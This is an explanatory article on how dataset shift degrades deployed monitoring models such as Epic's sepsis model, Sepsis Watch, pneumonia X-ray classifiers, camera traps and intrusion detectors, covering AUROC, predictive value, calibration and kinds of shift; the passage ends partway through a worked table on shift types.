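# Dataset shift and per-site recalibration of deployed monitoring models

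## What a monitoring model does and how its accuracy is measured

A monitoring model is a statistical or machine-learning model that scores a stream of cases, such as hospital patients, mammograms, readings from a machine on a production line, or messages to a chatbot, so that people can pick out the dangerous ones. Developers usually fit the model on data from a few places and then supply it to many others. Because sites differ in population, equipment and working habits, the same score may mean something different at a new site than it did where the model was developed. This problem arises from dataset shift, which is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes at the site and the one in the training data. In the notation of *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), P(X, Y) ≠ Q(X, Y), where X is the inputs, Y is the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0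 if not), P is the distribution in the training data and Q is the distribution at the site.

Recalibration is the usual remedy when a model loses accuracy. Whether it helps depends on which kind of accuracy was lost, and the kinds are easy to confuse.

### From measurement to alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early fluids and antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want early warning of it. Many hospitals in the United States use the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems builds into its electronic medical record. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's count of 731 hospitals running version 2 in August 2025.

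Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a model that predicts sepsis at three hospitals around Boston. Staff enter a patient's measurements in the record, and every 15 minutes the model, a large collection of decision trees, turns 66 features of that record into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Each health system picks its own alarm threshold. When a patient's score reaches or exceeds it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment for sepsis. The clinician may act on the alert or judge it false, and many hospitals let staff mute further alerts for some hours.

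No clinician in Boston saw the model's alerts during the study. This makes the counts more reliable, because the researchers identified sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, which live alerts can prompt.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Once the true outcomes are known, every case falls into one of four categories. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report these counts in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. ADNEX is a diagnostic aid that surgeons consult before an operation, so it is not strictly a monitor, but the counting is the same. At a probability threshold of 10%, the 894 women in the study divided as follows.

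| | Malignant tumor | Benign tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Probability below 10% | 20 | 296 |
| All women | 434 | 460 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs, here 434 of 894, or 49%. Sensitivity is the share of event cases that the model flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-event cases that it does not flag, 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, 414 of 578, or 72%. The person responding to an alarm has only the alarm to go on, so positive predictive value applies directly to their situation, while sensitivity and specificity are conditional on an outcome that nobody knows yet.

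All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not, because the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Pairing each of the 434 women who had a malignant tumor with each of the 460 who had a benign one gives 199,640 pairs. ADNEX gave the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumor in about 91% of these pairs, so its AUROC is 0.91. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

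Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 will have the event. The crudest check is to compare the sum of the predicted probabilities with the number of events. For ADNEX, the sum was roughly 353 malignant tumors, but there were 434. Its probabilities were therefore too low on average, even though it ranked these women very well by risk.

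### The same model at a different base rate

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and two sites each run 10,000 cases through it.

| Base rate | Events | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The model has not changed. The number of false alarms has hardly changed either, because almost everyone at both sites is a non-event case. What has collapsed is the number of events there are to find. The general formula, which Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) set out in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, is

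PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The same calculation is quicker in odds. An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of the event by 0.80/0.05, which is 16. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, a probability of 14%.

Even a very good test can give mostly false positives when the condition is rare. One of the physicians behind the formula worked out what a positive HIV test meant for an 18-year-old blood donor. The test had a sensitivity near 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her carried the virus, so her chance of being infected after testing positive was around 4%.

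Base rates can be lower for chatbot monitors than for most hospital monitors. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, though the company says this figure may change materially. In a million such messages, the monitor in the table would flag 400 of the 500 that contain these signs, along with almost 50,000 that do not. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.96%.

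Real hospitals show the effect too, though less neatly. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four health systems so that the sepsis model caught 60% of cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland the model had an AUROC of 0.92 and a specificity of 96%. At Oregon Health & Science University it did worse on both, with 0.85 and 88%. Yet 26% of the alarms in Oregon were right against 20% in Cleveland, because sepsis occurred in 6.4% of the Oregon stays and only 1.8% of the Cleveland ones. With Oregon's base rate and its own sensitivity and specificity, MetroHealth would have seen roughly half of its alarms come true. (Each system had first fitted the model to its own records, so these are close relatives of one model and not exact copies.)

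The base-rate calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but a change of population can change them too. Among the Boston patients, sepsis was ten times rarer in those under 34 than in those over 69 (0.7% against 7.0%). If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, a much smaller share of alarms would have been correct in the younger group. The share was in fact higher, at 22.9% against 13.7%. Specificity was 99.2% in the younger group and 67.8% in the older, presumably because many older patients without sepsis are ill in ways that resemble it. The younger group had only 54 cases of sepsis, but the gap in specificity is too wide to be explained by small numbers. The calculation is therefore reliable only if event cases look the same at both sites and non-event cases do too, which a site has to check.

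### What AUROC is good for

AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, so Romero-Brufau and colleagues advise against using it to choose an early warning score. They compare two hypothetical scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93, but at a sensitivity of 85%, only 11% of its alarms are correct, and staff must answer 16 calls a day for every 100 patients. The second has an AUROC of 0.88, but a ward might well prefer it because at a sensitivity of 70%, 30% of its alarms are correct and staff must answer only six calls a day for every 100 patients.

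Van Calster and colleagues reply to this criticism that there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, because it measures how well a model separates event cases from non-event cases and nobody should expect it to measure workload. They also accept that no value of AUROC is high enough to prove a model useful, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Someone deciding whether to switch a monitor on needs the positive predictive value and the number of alarms per day at the threshold in question. AUROC is useful for finding out why a monitor has got worse after a move, because a change in the base rate alone cannot lower it, so a fall means that something else has changed.

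Two AUROCs are comparable only if they are calculated on the same unit, such as a hospital stay or an hour. Tuttle and colleagues first used one score per hospital stay, taking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25, 14.5% of alarms were correct, or about six false alarms for each correct one. They then analyzed the same stays hour by hour, using the highest score of the past two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each correct one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been timely.

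The gap is sometimes smaller. When Wong and colleagues scored single predictions with a four-hour horizon instead of whole stays, the range across their four health systems fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.86. A hospital that compared its own hourly figure with a vendor's per-stay figure could still mistake a difference of that size for the effect of dataset shift.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

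Dividing the odds of every prediction by ten leaves a perfectly calibrated model's AUROC unchanged but makes its probabilities badly wrong. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 10, or 9%. A prediction of 80% drops to 29%, and one of 10% drops to 1.1%. AUROC stays the same because the patients are still ranked in the same order. But of every 100 patients now given a 9% risk, 50 have the event.

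These errors affect alarms when the threshold is a fixed probability. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor now raises an alarm only for patients whose true risk is about 53% or more, and it misses those between 10% and 53%. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example in which a heart-attack model's risk estimates are 20 times too low. The error doesn't change how the model ranks patients, but a patient whose real risk is 40% is told it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment.

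A model that overestimates risk causes too many alarms. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had compared on 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham model would select 206. The paper also notes that a model from a place where the disease is common tends to overestimate risk where the disease is rarer.

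A well-calibrated model can also rank patients poorly. If 3% of a site's patients have the event, a model that gives every patient a 3% risk is well calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, which makes it useless as a monitor.

### Three things a site can change

A site whose monitor performs badly can move the alarm threshold without changing the scores, or change how the model's scores are converted to probabilities. It can also change the model itself by altering its inputs, internal features or parameters.

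"Recalibration" commonly refers to any of three operations: moving the threshold, changing the map from scores to probabilities, or changing the model itself. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography system in the British health service, reports that live use at 12 sites revealed a shift "requiring threshold recalibration", which means moving the threshold. Swaminathan and colleagues use the word both for shifting a model's intercept, which moves every probability up or down together, and for revising its coefficients, which makes a different model. Tuttle and colleagues expect that the sepsis model would do better if it were "recalibrated" to their own hospitals' data, and the local option that Epic offers reweights the predictors inside the model. In the narrow sense, recalibration is only the change of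 map, while moving the threshold is called local threshold setting and changing the model is called adaptation.

The three operations repair different faults. If the predicted odds are all ten times too low, lowering the threshold from 10% to 1.1% restores exactly the missing alarms, but the probability a clinician sees beside each alarm is still wrong. A new map corrects the probability but can also change the alarms, and some measures of their accuracy may get worse. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on the ovarian tumor data and kept the threshold at 10%, the probabilities improved and sensitivity rose, but specificity and positive predictive value fell.

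Changing the threshold or rescaling the scores in a way that preserves their order cannot improve the ranking. If the sepsis model gives a patient with sepsis a lower score than a patient without it, that pair stays in the wrong order until somebody changes the model or its inputs.

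## How much accuracy monitoring models lose at new sites

Sepsis alarms are the best-documented case of monitoring models being used at new sites, because many hospitals run the same few models and some have published their own tests. The published results include large drops in how well the models rank patients by risk. The size of these drops is hard to establish because developers and hospitals often measured different things, and because a model's AUROC depends on which patients it ranks.

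### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model was a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient measurements and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns in its training data. Epic built it on pooled records from three health care organizations. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, also from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

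The first prominent outside test was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's range.

The hospital raised an alarm at a score of 6 or more. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 843 of the flagged stays, about 12%, were sepsis cases. Most of these alarms added little to what clinicians were already doing, since only 183 of the patients had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers also found poor calibration, so in Michigan version 1 fell short both in ranking patients by risk and in estimating their probability of sepsis.

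A single hospital's result could be unusually poor by chance. A later study applied version 1 to more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine networked hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022, and Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital from the study's researchers. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of encounters, had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56. The two with the highest AUROC, 0.72, had sepsis rates of 4.0% and 4.8%. The association between higher sepsis rates and lower AUROCs is strong, despite exceptions such as one hospital with a rate of 6.5% and an AUROC of only 0.60.

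A higher base rate cannot lower an AUROC by itself, so the sepsis rate must be a proxy for some other difference between these hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several chronic conditions. The researchers' explanation is that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people. If so, the non-event cases differed from one hospital to the next, much as they did between younger and older patients in Boston.

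Patel and colleagues pooled these results, which covered 922,754 encounters, into an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). This estimate is less firm than the number of encounters suggests, because nine of the eleven results come from the one hospital network and the other two come from the University of Michigan over overlapping periods. The researchers also estimated that 99.7% of the variation among the results reflected real differences rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to what another hospital would find.

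Other models from the same company lost much less. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests against 0.80 in Epic's own. Its readmission model fell from 0.73 to 0.70, and its end-of-life index fell from 0.89 to 0.76. However, two of the three outside tests of the end-of-life index covered only cancer patients, and the third, in people aged 65 or older, gave 0.82. These differences between models are a reason not to subtract a standard amount from every vendor's figure. Results for a single model also varied between groups of patients. The deterioration index ranged from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one of the Yale hospitals, even though its pooled result was close to Epic's.

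### How much of the loss came from the move

The difference between Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 does not measure the accuracy lost by moving to a new site, because the two analyses defined the outcome differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 researchers, who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two groups differed over how to define sepsis and when it begins. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened.

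Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that timing alone can change the result a lot. They calculated the AUROC of version 1 three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, changing only the cut-off time for the predictions they counted. For each stay, they used the highest score up to that time.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Share of alarms right |
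|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff had begun to treat or test for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The explanation is label leakage, which occurs when information about the answer gets into a model's inputs. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the model's score rises, and some hours later the patient formally meets the criteria. The score appears to predict sepsis but partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis stays, some sign of treatment or testing came before the patient met the criteria.

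The 0.47 probably overstates the problem slightly, because the record contains fewer laboratory results and orders early in a stay, which would give any model less data to use. But the three figures come from one model, one hospital and one set of patients, and they span a wider range than the gap between Epic and Michigan. The published numbers are therefore not enough to determine how much of that gap was caused by the change of hospital.

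The nine-hospital study is better evidence that the site affects accuracy, because one team tested one model at all nine hospitals. The AUROC varied by 0.18 across them. A developer's choice of definition cannot explain that difference, which is large enough to matter to a hospital deciding whether to switch the alarm on.

### Version 2, tuned to each site

Epic released a second version in 2022, a gradient-boosted tree model in which each decision tree corrects the errors of those before it. Hospitals can have it tuned on their own past records.

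Wong and colleagues tested the tuned version on 227,091 encounters at their four health systems, with each threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Share of alarms right | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Median stay, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% | 0.9 days |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% | 1.25 days |
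| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% | 0.2 days |

Epic had told the researchers that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at its own three test sites. Michigan's AUROC is just below that range, Oregon's is within it, and those of the other two sites are above it. These results show no sign of a general loss of ranking ability, a great improvement on version 1, but the AUROC still varies between sites.

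The scores varied much more than the AUROCs, and a hospital that looked only at its AUROC would not have noticed. At Emory, 60% of the patients who developed sepsis had scored 37 or more beforehand. At Michigan, the threshold had to be 14 to catch the same proportion. At 37, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases, and Emory's staff would have faced more false alarms at 14. The scores were not interchangeable even though every one of these systems had already tuned the model to its own records.

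This difference in scores does not prove that the model is badly calibrated. If sepsis at Michigan more often develops in patients with few warning signs, lower scores for those patients could be correct, and even a perfectly calibrated model would need a lower threshold there. Checking calibration requires comparing predicted with observed risk at each score.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates version 2 of a sepsis prediction model at Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals. The network trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023. The researchers then ran it silently on 198,494 new encounters from March to August 2024. Under the definition of sepsis used in training, the AUROC was 0.89 overall and hardly varied by type of hospital. It was 0.88 at the academic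 centers, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the small critical access hospitals.

The model ranked risk well at nine hospitals after training on their own data, but its score can't be used as a probability without recalibration. When the researchers read the 0–100 score as a probability, it differed from the observed frequency of sepsis by about 5 percentage points on average. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk.

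### Easy patients and hard patients

Wong and colleagues suggest that the tuned model ranked patients much better at MetroHealth than in Michigan because the two places see different kinds of sepsis. The Michigan and Oregon data came from tertiary centers, which take complicated cases from other hospitals. More of their patients developed sepsis after admission, when it is harder to recognize among other illnesses. At Emory and MetroHealth, more patients already had sepsis when they arrived.

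Results from Mass General Brigham suggest how much accuracy can vary between care settings within a single network. Dutta and colleagues tested whether each prediction correctly anticipated sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The model, its training and the computer system were the same throughout.

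In that study, 68% of patients went home from the emergency department without being admitted. Very few of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below septic patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are the ones a ward alarm has to rank, the AUROC for whole stays was only 0.75. The overall figure of 0.89 is higher largely because it includes so many comparisons between very sick patients and patients who were about to go home.

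A site can therefore report a higher AUROC because it counts more people who were never likely to develop sepsis. The median stay at Emory and MetroHealth was 0.2 days, or about five hours, which suggests that their figures include many such people. This may explain part of the difference between 0.82 and 0.92. If a monitor's AUROC falls when it moves from an emergency department to a ward, the model may still perform as well as before on each kind of patient.

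The exclusions in the four-system study complicate the comparison further. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but 10% at Emory. If those cases count as misses, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors may recognize many of these patients on arrival, in which case the lack of an alert does little harm. But a slow laboratory still limits what the monitor can do at its site, however well the model ranks patients.

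### What local tuning contributed

The four health systems also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Only version 2 was tuned to each hospital, which might suggest that local tuning recovered the accuracy version 1 had lost.

The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because too much else changed. Version 2 is a tree model, which can represent combinations of measurements that version 1's weighted sum cannot. Epic revised the predictors, after criticism of the use of antibiotics, and trained version 2 on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong and colleagues judged both versions by that clinical definition, which probably favored version 2. Staff also saw only version 2's alerts, and live alerts can prompt the orders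 that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which could have made version 2 look more accurate than it was. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

The best experiment would run version 2 with and without tuning on the same patients. The four health systems could not do this because they had all tuned the model first, and the researchers say they cannot comment on the untuned one. The nearest substitute is the Boston study by Tuttle and colleagues, which used Epic's untuned "global" version. Its AUROC of 0.86 per stay is in the middle of the range for the four tuned models. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, it caught 62% of sepsis cases, close enough to compare it with the others at 60%. At Emory, where the base rate was almost the same, 25% of alarms were correct, against 14.5% in Boston. At Michigan, where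 the base rate was slightly higher, only 13% were correct with a tuned model.

These figures could suggest that tuning helps a lot or does nothing, depending on the hospital chosen for comparison. The patients differ too much between the hospitals to tell which is true.

Hour-by-hour results look more favorable to tuning, but the studies' methods differ. With an eight-hour horizon, the untuned model in Boston had an AUROC of 0.62, while the locally trained one at Mass General Brigham had 0.84. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and then averaged them, so the result did not benefit from sepsis being most common soon after arrival, as it would in an analysis that pools all hours. The two studies also used slightly different criteria for sepsis. Some of the gap of 0.22 may well be due to tuning, and it is important to know how much, because tuning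 requires each hospital to assemble and check its own training records.

### Sepsis Watch, a model that traveled well

Duke University Hospital developed Sepsis Watch, a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's measurements in sequence and keeps a running summary of them. The model was trained on Duke encounters from October 2014 to December 2015, and Duke has used it since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four emergency departments.

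That is a striking result for a model tested in another state and another kind of hospital, at least four years later, over a period that included a pandemic. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports that the researchers set a threshold at each department to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Emergency department | AUROC | Share of alarms right at 60% sensitivity | Sepsis cases caught if 20% of alarms are to be right |
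|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 23.9% | 76.2% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 23.1% | 70.9% |
| Green (standalone) | 0.960 | 16.3% | 27.0% |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 0.928 | 20.1% | 61.2% |

Green, the department with the best AUROC, had the worst alarms. At a threshold where one alarm in five was correct, the model would catch only 27% of Green's sepsis cases. The model's ranking of patients held up at the new sites, but the usefulness of its alarms still differed a good deal between departments. Valan and colleagues report no calibration results and chose a separate threshold for each site, so their results don't show whether Duke's threshold would have worked in Ohio.

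Whether the model ranked patients less accurately in Ohio depends on which AUROC is the baseline. The preprint gives 0.882 for a held-out group at Duke, 0.943 for later Duke patients, and, in its discussion, 0.83 for "the original model". Three of the four Ohio departments show a small loss from 0.943, but all four show a gain over 0.83, which probably reflects a difference in patients or in counting.

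Sepsis Watch most likely held up where version 1 of Epic's model did not because of the patients it was tested on. The Ohio test covered only the first 36 hours of people who came through an emergency department, which is where sepsis models do best, while version 1 had to rank inpatients throughout their hospital stays. Epic's second version also reaches an AUROC of about 0.90 when tested only on emergency encounters, as Tuttle and colleagues note in their review of an earlier study of 35,076 such encounters. The apparent superiority of Sepsis Watch largely disappears when the models are compared in the same setting.

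The definition of sepsis probably mattered too. Valan and colleagues used clinical criteria that the Duke group had developed earlier, whereas the Michigan researchers judged version 1 by criteria different from those Epic had trained it on. The Sepsis Watch evaluation was also less independent, because most of the people who tested the model worked at Duke, its home institution, while outsiders tested version 1. That is no reason to disbelieve the numbers, but a customer may not match each input to a new hospital's records as accurately as the developers can.

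Sepsis Watch's AUROC of 0.92 may partly reflect clues from doctors who already suspected sepsis, although nobody has shown this. The model takes the administration of medicines as an input, its definition of sepsis requires a blood-culture order, and the researchers counted predictions right up to the moment the patient met that definition. Kamran and colleagues found that version 1 of Epic's model relied partly on clues from doctors' actions under these conditions. Its AUROC dropped especially far, to 0.53, when they excluded predictions made after a blood-culture order. Version 2 depended much less on such clues. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 in the four-system study when the researchers counted predictions only up to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

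### X-rays that gave away their hospital

Sepsis models use numbers that staff enter in a record. Models that use images can lose accuracy in a different way. The classic demonstration is a 2018 paper by John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image model, on the NIH and Mount Sinai images and kept Indiana as the new site.

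The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only about 1% of the roughly 3,800 images there showed pneumonia, but its entire confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885) is below 0.931.

Part of the explanation was that the hospital system could be identified from the images. The researchers trained a network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. This mattered because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have achieved an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined set.

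To test whether the difference in base rates could cause the loss of accuracy, the researchers built new training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home test. With a tenfold difference between the hospitals, it did better on its home test but not in Indiana. The network had apparently learned to use the hospital as evidence of pneumonia, which did not help in Indiana.

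Part of the 0.116 drop in AUROC therefore reflects an inflated home figure rather than a lost ability to detect pneumonia. The home figure included comparisons between a sick patient in New York and a healthy one in Maryland, which a doctor at either hospital would never need the model to make. A developer can expose the problem before releasing the model to other sites by calculating AUROC within each hospital separately.

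The study measured ranking, not calibration, but a change in base rate of this size would also make the predicted probabilities less accurate. A network trained on images of which about a third showed pneumonia would greatly overestimate the risk in Indiana, where the rate was 1%, unless its probabilities were corrected. That correction would leave the AUROC at 0.815.

### Wildlife cameras and network traffic

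Wildlife researchers can measure the effect of a new site more cleanly because they have hundreds of nearly identical monitors. These are camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something moves in front of them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021), a collection of data sets for measuring how models cope with new conditions, includes a standard test of this effect called iWildCam. It contains about 203,000 pictures from 323 cameras, and the model has to identify the animal from 182 categories. Researchers train the model on pictures from 243 of the cameras, then test it on other pictures from those cameras and on pictures from 48 new ones.

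A standard image network's accuracy fell from about 75.7% at familiar cameras to 71.6% at new ones, while its macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0. For each species, macro F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of that species' pictures that the model finds. It then averages over species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common deer. The model coped with the common categories at new locations but did much worse on the rare ones. Macro F1 is therefore the more important score for a monitor meant to catch rare events.

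Larger models pretrained on enormous collections of captioned images did better at both familiar and new cameras. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Sachin Goyal, Ananya Kumar and colleagues (2023) reached a macro F1 of 59.9 at familiar cameras and 46.0 at new ones. Their model was almost as good at new cameras as the earlier network had been at familiar ones, but the drop from familiar to new cameras shrank only from 16 points to 14.

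Macro F1 does not separate ranking from calibration, because it depends on which species gets the highest score in each picture. The headline results could therefore reflect a fault in either. Suppose the scores for one rare cat are all too low at a new camera, perhaps because the background is darker. The model will label the cat as other animals and the F1 for that cat will collapse, even if pictures with the cat still get higher cat scores than pictures without it. Raising those scores would recover many of the missed cats, but no such adjustment will help if the model cannot distinguish the cat from the background.

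The loss is larger for network intrusion detectors, which score records of computer traffic so that security staff can find attacks. In *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection*, Marco Cantone, Claudio Marrocco and Alessandro Bria (2024) trained four kinds of classifier on four data sets and tested each classifier on data from the same data set and from the others. The results were nearly perfect within a data set, but accuracy on the other data sets was no better than chance except for a few combinations of attack and data set.

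A threshold that no longer fits could explain part of that collapse, since accuracy, like F1, is measured after the threshold is applied. But the researchers also found anomalies in the data that kept the classifiers from generalizing. The data sets recorded staged attacks on test networks, and two of the four were corrected versions of the other two, so they are a narrow sample of the networks that companies run. The results are good reason to distrust a near-perfect score from a single network, but they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a deployed detector would lose at a new customer's site.

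## The kinds of dataset shift and how a site can tell them apart

A monitor's accuracy can fall by the same amount at two hospitals for unrelated reasons, and a remedy that works at one may do harm at the other. Statisticians classify these reasons by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes has changed. This classification is hard to apply at a new site, which usually has plenty of inputs but few confirmed outcomes.

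### Splitting the joint distribution

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. There are two ways to split it into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

P(X) is how common each input is. P(Y | X) is the probability of the event for a case with that input, which a monitoring model is meant to estimate. P(Y) is the base rate, and P(X | Y) is how common each input is among event cases and among non-event cases.

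With P for the training data and Q for the site, the three standard kinds of shift are:

- Covariate shift: Q(X) differs from P(X), but Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). The site has a different mix of cases, and each input carries the same risk as before.
- Base-rate shift: Q(Y) differs from P(Y), but Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y). The event is more or less common, and both event cases and non-event cases look as they did.
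- Concept shift: Q(Y | X) differs from P(Y | X). The same input carries a different risk.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth kind of shift, in which P(X | Y) changes but the base rate stays the same. Its example is imaging equipment that produces a different picture of the same disease.

These kinds overlap more than the list suggests. By Bayes' rule, a base-rate shift multiplies the odds of the event by the same number for every input:

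site odds given X = training odds given X × (site base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds).

The same input therefore carries a different risk after a base-rate shift, which could literally be called a concept shift. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a software library for studying dataset shift, avoids this overlap by requiring P(X) to stay the same in a concept shift. That requirement excludes many real cases, such as a new treatment that also changes who comes to the hospital. It is more practical to reserve "concept shift" for changes in P(Y | X) that no single multiplier explains, because a site that knows the multiplier can correct every probability at once, which it can't do after a concept shift.

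### One monitor, five changes

An imaginary sepsis monitor has one input, whether a patient's pulse is fast. It was trained on 1,000 patients at one hospital. Sepsis developed in 40 of the 100 patients with a fast pulse and in 10 of the other 900. The monitor therefore gives a risk of 40% for a fast pulse and 1.1% otherwise, and it raises an alarm for every fast pulse. The table shows five ways in which another hospital with 1,000 patients might differ.

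| | Patients with fast pulse | Sepsis cases | Sepsis rate, fast pulse | Sepsis rate, others | Fast pulse among septic patients | Fast pulse among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 100 | 50 | 40% | 1.1% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Covariate shift | 280 | 120 | 40% | 1.1% | 93% | 19.1% |
| Base-rate shift | 137 | 100 | 58% | 2.3% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Concept shift | 100 | 50 | 20% | 3.3% | 40% | 8.4% |
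| Changed measurement | 180 | 50 | 27% | 0.2% | 96% | 13.9% |
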